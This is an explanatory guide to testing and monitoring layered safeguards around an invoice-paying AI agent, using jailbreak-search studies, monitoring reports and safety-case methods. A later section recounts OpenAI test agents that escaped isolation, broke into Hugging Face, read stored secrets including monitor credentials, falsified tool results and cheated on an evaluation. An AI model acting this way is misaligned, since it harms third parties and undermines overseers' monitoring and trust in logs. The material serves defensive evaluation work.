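Counting joint misses helps the invoice company choose components, but it doesn't predict what the finished pipeline will let through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted what a stack of safeguards would let through, then tested the assembled stack. The safeguards protect a chat model that should refuse harmful requests. Because the study covers single-turn chat and not agents, the company can use its method but not its numbers.

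### Three questions that need separate tests

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions:

- Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard, if a tester can word the request differently for each one?
- Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same input?
- What gets through the assembled stack when a tester works against all of it at once?

Suppose a tester wants the invoice agent to pay a false account. One email gets past the injection scanner and a differently worded one gets past the LLM judge, but neither would get past both. The two components are vulnerable to the same fraud, but the joint-miss formula applies only when they are tested on the same inputs, so the results from these two emails can't go into it.

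Testing each component separately on the same inputs doesn't show what the whole pipeline will let through, because the components run in sequence and a sanitizer can change the text that a later judge receives. It may also be much harder to write an email that gets past every component than one that gets past a single component.

### Seven layers around two chat models

The stack had seven layers:

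| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with stretches of text that the chat model finds improbable |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts whose surface text looks unusual, without using a model |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies the chat model's internal activity near the start of its computation |
| Middle-layer probe | Does the same about halfway through |
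| Guard model | Checks prompts and responses against a safety policy, using a separate language model |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Gives the chat model standing instructions that make it readier to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Sends several slightly altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority response |

Alotaibi and Ahmed put these layers around two older open models, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran an automated search for wordings that would get the request answered. They repeated the search three times against each layer, for 300 attempts per layer. They used Vicuna as the main model because it refuses less readily, and they could only study shared failures if the safeguards sometimes failed.

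The experiment also included three runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguards. These runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of φ = 0.620. Two safeguards could therefore show a φ of about 0.6 only because some requests are easy to get answered. Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, five exceeded 0.620, by at most 0.026. The three correlations behind that average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so the experiment gives no evidence that any pair of safeguards shares a weakness beyond what the search produces by itself. Among pairs without the guard model, adjusting for how easily Vicuna answered each request removed 71% of the association. This is the effect of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

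The control needs more than two runs. On Llama 2, agreement between the first two runs was 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, which eight pairs exceeded.

To test shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 prompts to every layer. On Vicuna, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the chat model's own responses. This gave them a φ of 1.000, which could be mistaken for a perfect tendency to fail together. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the prompts, but almost none of those would have succeeded without it. A component can therefore have a high block rate and add very little protection. The invoice company needs to run its agent without any safety components to find out which frauds it would fail to carry out anyway.

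### Predictions and measurements

The table compares predictions from testing each layer separately with measurements on the assembled stack, all using Vicuna. For harmful requests, the prediction is the share that got past every layer in the separate tests. For harmless requests, it is the share that at least one layer refused in those tests.

| Result | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got through all seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% |
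| Harmful requests that got through six layers, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, 100 requests | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless requests refused, another 400 requests | 90% | 99.5% |

The difference in the first row is too small to mean anything. Without the guard model, the best single layer let through 64.7%. The predicted improvement over that layer was about 17 percentage points, but the assembled stack improved on it by about 7.

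Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between layers, but for harmful requests, chance in the search could explain much of them. With no safeguards, one search succeeded on 74% of requests. Two such searches with a correlation of 0.620 would both succeed on only 0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67%. If two layers did nothing, a search against both would still succeed on 74% of requests, so the prediction would be about 7 points too low. The four tested pairs of layers had gaps of 6.7 to 8.7 points.

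The false refusals are much better evidence of interaction because they involved no search. The first set of harmless requests was the same in all three repetitions, and so was the gap. The stack refused 23 of the 100 requests that no layer had refused alone. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change what the chat model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. Adding up each layer's false alarms would have missed these cases.

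The guard model's result depended heavily on the test. It let through 3% of attempts in the original search but 19% in a second family of automated tests, which used about a thirtieth as many wordings. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still stopped about 81% of attempts in the second family, but 78% failed even without a safeguard. This comparison is rough because each figure comes from a separate search, but it suggests that the guard added little protection against the second family. A company that had used only the original search would have considered the guard its most valuable layer.

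### A test plan for the invoice agent

The company should test the pipeline in a copy of its working environment, with a test mailbox, copied supplier records and a simulated bank. The components should run in their real order, with the thresholds and time limits they will have in use. Clerks should handle reviews at their normal pace alongside their other work. The environment also needs a clock that staff can move forward, because the confirmation gate checks each payment again on its due date.

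One possible set of 600 sessions is:

| Kind of session | Number (illustrative) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice | 250 | The account number matches the supplier's record |
| Honest change of bank | 100 | A clerk has confirmed the new number |
| Difficult but honest | 50 | The invoice is in Polish, or has a 40-page attachment |
| Fraud without instructions | 110 | A hacked mailbox sends a false account number |
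| Fraud with planted instructions | 50 | An attachment tells the agent to change the supplier's account |
| False number in a trusted source | 40 | Someone has edited the supplier portal |

Many of the fraudulent test cases should be paired with a legitimate request that has the same wording but a different account number, one that a clerk has confirmed. A pipeline that blocks both is not distinguishing fraud from legitimate requests. Some frauds should also span two sessions, with the false account number entering the supplier's record on Monday and the payment request arriving on Friday.

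A fraudulent session passes if no money goes to an account without a verified source and no unverified number remains in the supplier's record. An honest session passes if the correct account receives the correct amount once, by the due date. Staff can check whether a session meets these criteria using the simulated bank's list of payments and the accounting records, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed had to rely on a language model to grade most responses. When that model judged the same material twice, its label changed 4.7% of the time. If the invoice agent crashes before it reads the fraudulent email, staff should repeat the session, because the pipeline has not stopped anything.

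Because the agent won't take identical steps each time, Mirto and colleagues argue that validation has to establish which variation is acceptable. It doesn't matter if the agent looks up a supplier twice in one run and once in another, but the account that receives the money must not change. Staff should run every session several times and record how often each one fails, because an average could hide a fraud that succeeds in one run out of five.

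### Removing components

Running the same sessions with a component removed shows what it contributes to the whole. Here are possible results for the 200 fraudulent and 400 honest sessions, all illustrative:

| Configuration | Frauds paid | Honest invoices paid late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| No components | 164 | 6 |
| Full pipeline | 4 | 22 |
| Without the injection scanner | 4 | 15 |
| Without the provenance check | 4 | 22 |
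| Without the drift detector | 4 | 18 |
| Without the confirmation gate | 30 | 22 |
| Without the provenance check and the gate | 140 | 17 |

The agent does not pay 36 of the frauds even without any safety components, so those should not be counted as frauds the pipeline stopped. In the four frauds that get through the full pipeline, a clerk confirmed a false number, and no software component can detect that.

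Removing the provenance check alone changes neither column because the gate stops the same payments. When both are missing, however, 110 more frauds succeed than when only the gate is missing. Removing components one at a time therefore understates the value of those that back each other up. Testing every combination of four components would take 16 configurations, which is feasible here, but the number doubles with each added component. At a minimum, the company should test removing together any components that stop the same cases.

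The scanner stops no additional frauds in this test and delays seven honest invoices. It may still be worth keeping, because planted instructions could cause damage that the payment criteria don't measure. In the last row, it probably keeps the number of frauds from reaching 164. Before deciding, the company could raise the scanner's threshold and count the delays again.

Staff should change only one thing at a time. If they remove the scanner but the harness still waits for its verdict, the test measures the effect of a timeout instead of the scanner's contribution. The harness therefore has to treat a removed component as deliberately absent.

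### Injecting faults

A component that is present can still fail, so staff should also introduce errors on purpose. This is called fault injection. Mirto and colleagues list it separately from other test methods because it covers both how the parts interact and how they cope with an unreliable environment. For the invoice pipeline, the expected results follow from the decision table:

| Fault | How staff introduce it | Fraudulent session | Honest session |
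|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped event | Delete the `save_note` event before it reaches the event record | The harness finds a gap in the numbering and holds the payment | A clerk resolves the gap and the payment goes out on time |
| Late verdict | Delay the provenance check beyond its time limit | The change of bank details does not take effect | The harness runs the check again and continues |
| Missing label | Store a note without its source | The account number counts as untrusted | A clerk confirms the number and the agent pays |
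| Unreadable verdict | Return the word "high" where the harness expects a number | The harness treats the component as unavailable | The harness tries again before it alerts a clerk |
| No answer from a clerk | Leave a review open | The harness makes no payment | A second clerk answers before the due date |

The last column is important because a harness that stops permanently at every fault would pass all the fraudulent sessions. An honest session tests whether it can also recover. Staff should check in a separate test log that each fault occurred, since an injected delay shorter than the time limit would not cause a timeout.

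Faults can also occur together, so the test should include an outage at a shared provider that delays the scanner and an LLM judge at once. Staff should vary when they inject the late verdict. A delay before the payment request tests the time limit, and a verdict that arrives after the harness has timed out tests whether an old "allow" can release a later payment.

Such a test would suit OpenAI's Control Room service. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model engine gets permission from Control Room before returning a response and blocks requests if the service fails. Staff could test this by switching off the service during a task. The article says stopping a task can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are cached, so a good test would also measure how much an agent can still do in that time.

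### What public benchmarks can supply

AgentDojo can give the company a useful early check because it scores both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether an attack succeeded. A team can run its assembled pipeline on AgentDojo's tasks and find a badly connected component before building its own tests. The team should still review the automatic scores by hand, as Costa and colleagues did.

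The attacks in AgentDojo are planted instructions, so they don't cover an ordinary invoice with a false account number. The benchmark also can't reproduce the company's clerks, time limits or 30-day payment terms. Because it is public, component developers may already have tuned their products on it.

Agent-SafetyBench and Agent Security Bench, which Zhang and colleagues used to test harness updates, offer more simulated tasks and harms. The NeuroTaint benchmark supplies labelled data flows for testing a provenance check. None of these benchmarks includes the company's own connections between components, so the company can use public tasks to find bugs but needs its own sessions to estimate how often its pipeline fails.

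### Counting detections at the last stage

When a pipeline sends suspicious cases to people, detection also depends on their review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. A monitor reads transcripts after the agents have acted, and people review what it flags. Companies test this process with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions.

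GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts pass later filters and reach human review. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this provides little information if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from these reports how effective either company's monitoring is overall, though this doesn't show that the monitoring is poor.

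The invoice company could have the same problem if it reported only its components' flags. Suppose it runs 1,000 fraudulent sessions through a pipeline with these illustrative rates:

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Frauds remaining in the count |
|---|---|---|
| A component flags the session | 0.90 | 900 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 0.70 | 630 |
| A clerk reviews it before the payment leaves | 0.80 | 504 |
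| The clerk judges it correctly | 0.90 | about 454 |

The pipeline detects 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.45 of the frauds, half the first stage's rate. The stages do not need to be independent for this multiplication to be valid, because each rate applies only to the frauds that remain after the previous stage. If the company took the clerks' 0.90 from a separate test with easy frauds, the product could be badly wrong.

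The table also shows that improving the filters could raise the final rate more than improving the component that flags fraud. If that component flagged every fraud, the final rate would rise only to about 0.50. If the filters kept 90% of the flags, it would rise to 0.58. But the filters exist to reduce false alarms, so keeping more flags would give the clerks more to read, and they might finish fewer reviews in time. To measure the overall effect, the company has to change the filters and run the whole chain again.

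GovAI recommends that companies report what share of outputs they monitor. If the invoice pipeline checked only 80% of sessions, and frauds were equally common in the rest, the rate in the example would fall from 0.45 to 0.36. GovAI also asks companies to report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. All these figures depend on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

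OpenAI monitors training and evaluation in similar stages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. The article gives no detection rates for any stage, so readers can't calculate how many harmful runs the process would stop.

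### How many sessions are enough?

The 3/n limit for a test with no misses comes from a short calculation. If the pipeline really misses a fraction p of frauds, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing none in n independent sessions. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a pipeline has no misses in 300 independent sessions, testers can conclude only that its miss rate is below about 1% for sessions like those tested. One miss raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The full pipeline missed four of 200 frauds, so the company could claim only that the miss rate is below about 4.5%.

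If the company fixes the problem that caused those four misses, for example by giving clerks the telephone numbers from the original contracts, it needs new sessions to support the 1% claim. Running the same 200 frauds again would show only that the fix works on cases the company has already adapted the pipeline to.

Repeated runs of the same request also provide less evidence than the same number of different requests. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 requests three times each against the seven-layer stack and found no successful attack in the 300 attempts. They reported this as no success within their search budget, not as a success rate of zero. If the three attempts on each request always had the same outcome, the evidence would support only an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate. An attacker who adapts to the pipeline can also succeed more often than results from any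 fixed test set suggest.

In the illustrative test, 22 of 400 honest invoices (5.5%) were late or unpaid, but the test deliberately included many changes of bank, so this rate needs adjusting to the company's real mix of invoices. Suppose 10 of the 100 honest invoices with a change of bank were late or unpaid, and 12 of the other 300. If only 5% of the company's real invoices involve a change of bank, and the rest resemble those 300, the expected rate is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 4.3%. The company should report results for each kind of session so that it can redo this calculation when its mix of invoices changes.

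### From test results to a safety case

The company now needs to decide whether its component tests, interface tests and results for the whole pipeline together justify letting the agent make payments. It can organize that argument as a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

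*Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method to advanced AI. It begins by defining the whole system and the decision to be made, then breaks a broad claim that nothing terrible will happen into specific outcomes that must not occur. For the invoice company, the main claim could be that the agent is safe enough to pay invoices up to €10,000, with the current model and components. One unacceptable outcome is a payment to an account without a verified source. The argument against that outcome could look like this:

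| Supporting claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate rejects every number that is not on the confirmation form | Component tests with swapped digits, extra spaces and foreign account formats | The gate accepts a number that differs from the form |
| Every payment passes through the gate | Interface tests and injected faults | The bank lists a payment that has no gate verdict in the event record |
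| The agent cannot write to the confirmation form | Interface tests of the agent's permissions | An entry on the form that no clerk made |
| Clerks confirm only genuine numbers | Test frauds among their ordinary reviews | A clerk calls the telephone number on a false invoice |
| The parts stop frauds when they work together | No misses in 300 new fraudulent sessions | A fraud gets through, or a real fraud differs from all the tested ones |

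The different kinds of evidence make up for each other's limits. The 300 sessions cover interactions that nobody predicted, but they support only a 1% limit for similar frauds. The gate follows a fixed rule, so staff can test it on many thousands of account numbers and inspect its code. If every payment also passes through the gate, there is reason to expect the result to hold for frauds worded in ways that nobody tested. The interface tests link the two by checking the assumptions in the contracts between components.

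A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is accurate. If the company tested the gate only on `schedule_payment`, and an employee later gave the agent access to a second payment tool, the claim about every payment would be false even though the component results were still accurate. Listing a finding that would defeat each claim helps the company notice this.

OpenAI has proposed a similar discipline for training its most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It described full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

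The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines that cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They combine training that discourages unwanted behaviour, containment that limits what a model can reach, and live monitoring that can pause a run. To test containment, OpenAI recommends having models from the training run try to break out of the test environment. This is an interface test because it checks whether the model can get around the barrier as well as whether the barrier works as specified.

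OpenAI's review procedure would also suit a much smaller company. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a colleague who did not write the safety case looks for gaps in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team must respond, and then any of the senior reviewers can veto the run. At the invoice company, an accountant could write the dissent report and look for ways a wrong payment could be made without contradicting any line of the table. For example, a fraudster could replace the telephone number in the company's copy of the original contract.

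By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was judging at each stage whether its combined protections were sufficient for a model's capabilities and access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has also brought in outside assessors to complement these safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage it, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

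Dividing the argument this way gives outsiders specific claims to test, and a failed claim would show where the argument needs repair. Even when reasoning is detectable, a monitor still has to flag it, later filters have to keep the flag, and somebody has to judge the flagged reasoning correctly in time to act. A safety case claiming that subversion would be stopped would need results from that last stage as well.

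## Running the pipeline and rechecking it after changes

A third of the invoice agent's 600 test sessions were fraudulent. In daily use nearly every session is legitimate, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts.

### When harmful sessions are rare

Suppose 20 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and the pipeline flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones (illustrative). It then flags 18 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 18 of about 1,018 alerts (1.8%) are real. This share is the pipeline's precision. If a share π of sessions is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

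precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On the 600 test sessions, the same pipeline would flag 180 frauds and four honest sessions, a precision of 98%. The company could therefore get good test results and still receive dozens of false alerts for every real one in deployment.

Catching more harmful sessions would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the pipeline caught all 20, only 20 of about 1,020 alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%, or one harmless session in 5,550. A second stage can achieve part of that reduction. In Anthropic's tests, the slow stage of Claude Code's gate cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also 11% of the real ones. At those rates, about 16 of 66 alerts would be real, but the second stage would dismiss two harmful sessions that the first stage had caught.

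At 200 sessions a day, the company would get about two alerts a day, which a clerk could review in half an hour. But the clerk would see a real fraud only about once every four weeks, so they could approve every alert and still be right 98% of the time. Test frauds in the queue give the clerk a reason to check each one carefully.

It is hard to tell from live results what the pipeline misses. Here, two of the roughly 99,000 unflagged sessions are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have only a 2% chance of including either. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal misses either, because a monitor that never raised an alert would still classify about 99.98% of sessions correctly.

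### Snowflake's flagged sessions

Snowflake, a company that sells data and AI services, has published some real figures for its own detector, which analyzes an agent's whole trajectory. Reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged:

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
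| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The precision was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how many of the 28 unresolved sessions were true positives. Snowflake warns that this range doesn't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used conservative criteria. Snowflake gives no miss rate and doesn't say how many sessions the detector examined, so readers can't calculate its false-alarm rate either. Although Snowflake is describing its own product, a vendor has little reason to exaggerate how often its detector flags legitimate work.

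Much of that work involved the same operations as an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing security, so reviewers had to find out who had requested it and whether that person had permission. The invoice company has the same problem with changes to bank details, and the clerk's confirmation in the event record solves much of it.

In another post, Snowflake describes a two-stage version that processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, it flagged three people. Further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace. This rate of one in three isn't directly comparable with the rate of 21 in 610, because it counts people rather than sessions.

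Snowflake also had three reasoning models review every trace in its evaluation and sent their disagreements to people. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but people would not see a harmful session that all three models judged harmless. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses this review found.

OpenAI's internal monitor for coding agents raises alerts even less often. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories, and none triggered the highest level. Staff deliberately testing the system triggered many of the alerts, so the total is of little use for estimating the monitor's precision.

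### Getting alerts to a person in time

One bad session can set off several components. If each sends its own alert, a clerk may work through three cases about one payment, or clear the first without knowing about the others. Snowflake's detector splits long sessions into overlapping pieces, then merges the findings into one result per session that still points to the original events. The invoice company should merge its alerts in the same way. It should also link sessions that share a sender or an account number, because a fraudster with access to a supplier's mailbox may send ten invoices.

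Snowflake's reviewers can confirm a detection, mark the activity as legitimate or ask for more context. They must give a reason, which nobody can overwrite later. Snowflake's software also shows model errors and unreadable outputs as failures, so they can't be mistaken for clean results.

Clerks should review cases in order of how soon the damage becomes irreversible, taking larger payments first when several are due on the same day. If they can review ten cases a day and a bank merger triggers 60 alerts at once, the last case waits six days. That is acceptable for a payment due in three weeks, but the harness has to hold a payment due tomorrow until someone answers.

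Other agents can do harm immediately, so a daily review would be far too slow for them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

### What monitoring costs

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic did this by running a lightweight check on everything and a costly one only on the small share that looked risky. If the first check adds a fraction c₁ to the running cost, the second adds c₂, and a share s of the traffic reaches the second, the total is

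c = c₁ + s·c₂.

With illustrative values of c₁ = 0.5%, c₂ = 25% and s = 2%, the total is 1%. The saving shrinks as the first check flags more, and at s = 50% the total would be 13%.

Monitoring an agent can take more compute than monitoring a chatbot because the history gets longer at every step. If each step adds k tokens and a judge rereads the whole history each time, it reads k·n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. That is 3.5 times the length of the trajectory for six steps and 25.5 times for 50 steps. Reusing earlier computation or running the judge only before consequential actions can reduce the compute needed.

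Logging also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and concentrating monitoring on high-stakes agents. They point to network security, where operators may log one packet in a thousand. Sampling this way would break the links between the invoice agent's sessions, so the company should save money by storing fewer system calls instead.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. The case is useful because both companies had monitoring, and outside investigators later examined the agents' records. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

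| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an internal service is compromised and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
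| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI leads staff to start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among preserved files, and the two companies compare evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

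It took about nine days from the first compromise to connect the attack to OpenAI. The public announcement came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure and at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. The link came from credentials that both companies had found, and from an OpenAI hostname and an outside account that also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname.

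OpenAI's infrastructure monitoring produced warnings before the attack, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. People traced the June alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue, so a better detector alone would not have fixed that failure. The July response was also slow compared with the agents. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the first alert, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't say whether any agent used those credentials to interfere with the tool.

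OpenAI also monitored some models' written reasoning, but mainly in internal coding work, not in research evaluations like this one. It says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the claim after the event and gives no false-alarm rate. For the alert to help, the team would also have had to respond differently than on-call staff did in June.

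Hugging Face detected the attack from its own side by using a language model to sort security signals and then correlating them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models had refused to process the attack logs, so staff ran an open-weight model on their own servers. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. The disclosure doesn't give the time between the first intrusion and the first alert.

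Logs of an agent's actions can establish what it did and still leave its reason unclear. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face of about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters, based partly on logs from a sandbox the agents had used. Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days with access to the agents' reasoning. They found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them.

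The attack was much harder to reconstruct because it involved many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to run in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent would often use what another had discovered, so a single transcript often contained only part of a chain. METR had to trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them. A pipeline that reviews each session separately would have treated the attack as about 700 separate cases.

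The records also had gaps:

- Transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- METR's transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Many lacked small parts, partly because some agents' containers had reset.
- In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified some tool results. METR found only small-scale tests but could not rule out subtler changes.

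OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. METR found false tool results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, so the two accounts conflict unless the graders and monitors used different logs. This gives the invoice company another reason to take the observed effect of a payment from the accounting system.

METR's analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts. AI agents did most of the reading, and METR did not always notice their errors at first. OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were outside METR's scope, so METR offers no independent judgement of how well the monitoring worked.

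### The smallest retest after each change

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Its report mentions several fixes but no test of the rebuilt environment before the restart. The invoice company will rarely face anything so serious, but a routine change can also invalidate an earlier test result.

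| Change | Result that may no longer hold | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which frauds the agent would carry out, and what counts as normal behaviour | Run the fixed test sessions several times on both versions, and collect new reference sessions for the drift detector |
| Prompt | The order of the agent's steps and its response to planted instructions | Run the sessions that the new wording affects, plus all frauds with planted instructions |
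| Tool | The claim that every payment passes through the gate | Try every route to a payment, and run frauds that use the new or changed tool |
| Memory | Labels survive in notes | Save, summarize and reread labelled numbers, then run the frauds that span two sessions |
| Threshold | Misses and false alarms | Apply the new threshold to stored scores; if an alert can change the agent's next step, run the sessions again |
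| Component update | Solo and joint misses, and the meaning of its scores | Run old and new versions on the same sessions, and inject one timeout and one unreadable verdict |
| Traffic | The expected false-alarm rate and the share of frauds caught | Recalculate results for the new mix, and add sessions for any new language or invoice format |

The company may not hear about every change. A provider may substitute a model version nobody requested, as happened in Yang's study, so a new version name in the event record should automatically trigger the first retest. When two changes arrive at once, staff should test them both separately and together, because Zhang and colleagues found harness updates that caused harm only in combination.

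A small retest can detect a serious fault, but it can't show that the pipeline still meets its original miss rate. If a change makes the pipeline miss 10% of frauds, a retest on 30 independent frauds has a 96% chance of producing at least one miss. If the change makes it miss 2%, the chance is only 45%. A company that wants to keep claiming a miss rate below 1% after a new model version still needs to test the pipeline on about 300 new frauds and find no misses.

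An updated detector can run on live traffic before it is allowed to block anything. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* describes a log mode for this purpose, in which operators can examine detections before they turn on blocking. The trial gives the company a realistic false-alarm rate, but the traffic will probably contain too few frauds to measure how many the detector misses. The old version should keep blocking during the trial.

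### Safety updates that weaken earlier ones

The company should retest a new model version even if the provider describes it as safer. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers train one defence into a model and later add another. The study used six defences, two each for safety, privacy and fairness, on six open models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. Each defence could be followed by any of the four that addressed a different risk, which made 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 in all.

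Let S₀ be the first risk before any defence, S₁ the same risk after the first defence, and S₂ the risk after both. The share of the first improvement that the second defence reverses is

R = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁).

On the smallest Llama model, safety training reduced the rate of harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests from about 65% (calculated from the published figures) to 46.7%. Training the model to forget certain private data then raised the rate to 51.0%, so R ≈ 0.23. On the larger Gemma model, with the same two defences in the same order, the second lowered the rate further.

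Meng and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but increased the risk targeted by the first. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 pairs. By the published values of R, the second defence reversed more than a tenth of the earlier improvement in 31 of these conflicts, while in some others the reversal was close to zero. Order also mattered. On the smallest Llama model, applying a different privacy defence after safety training reversed 31% of the safety gain, but applying the same safety training after that privacy defence did not weaken it.

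The researchers trained each combination only once, so another run might turn some conflicts into improvements or the reverse. The 57 cases are good evidence that a later safety change can weaken an earlier one, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. The study also tested changes to the models themselves. A runtime monitor doesn't alter the agent's model, so we can't use these results to predict whether adding a scanner would weaken a payment gate.

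### A recheck schedule for the invoice agent

Some failures happen without any deliberate change. An expired password could stop the scanner from receiving emails, and the empty alert list would look the same as in a week with nothing to flag. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes automated probers that regularly test whether controls still work. The invoice company can run similar tests using known frauds.

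| When | Check | Sign of a silent component |
|---|---|---|
| Every session | The harness counts events and verdicts | The event numbers have a gap, or an email has no scanner verdict |
| Every day | Staff send one test fraud through the live pipeline and compare payments with the bank's list | A component no longer catches a kind of fraud it used to catch, or the event record lacks a payment |
| Every week | Staff count alerts by component and put a test fraud in the clerks' queue | A component that normally raises alerts has raised none, or a clerk approves the fraud |
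| Every month | Staff run 30 frauds and 30 honest sessions in the test environment | Results are worse than last month's |
| Every three months | Staff add new frauds and compare the test set with current invoices | A new kind of fraud gets through |
| After any change | Staff run the retest listed for that change | A test that passed before now fails |

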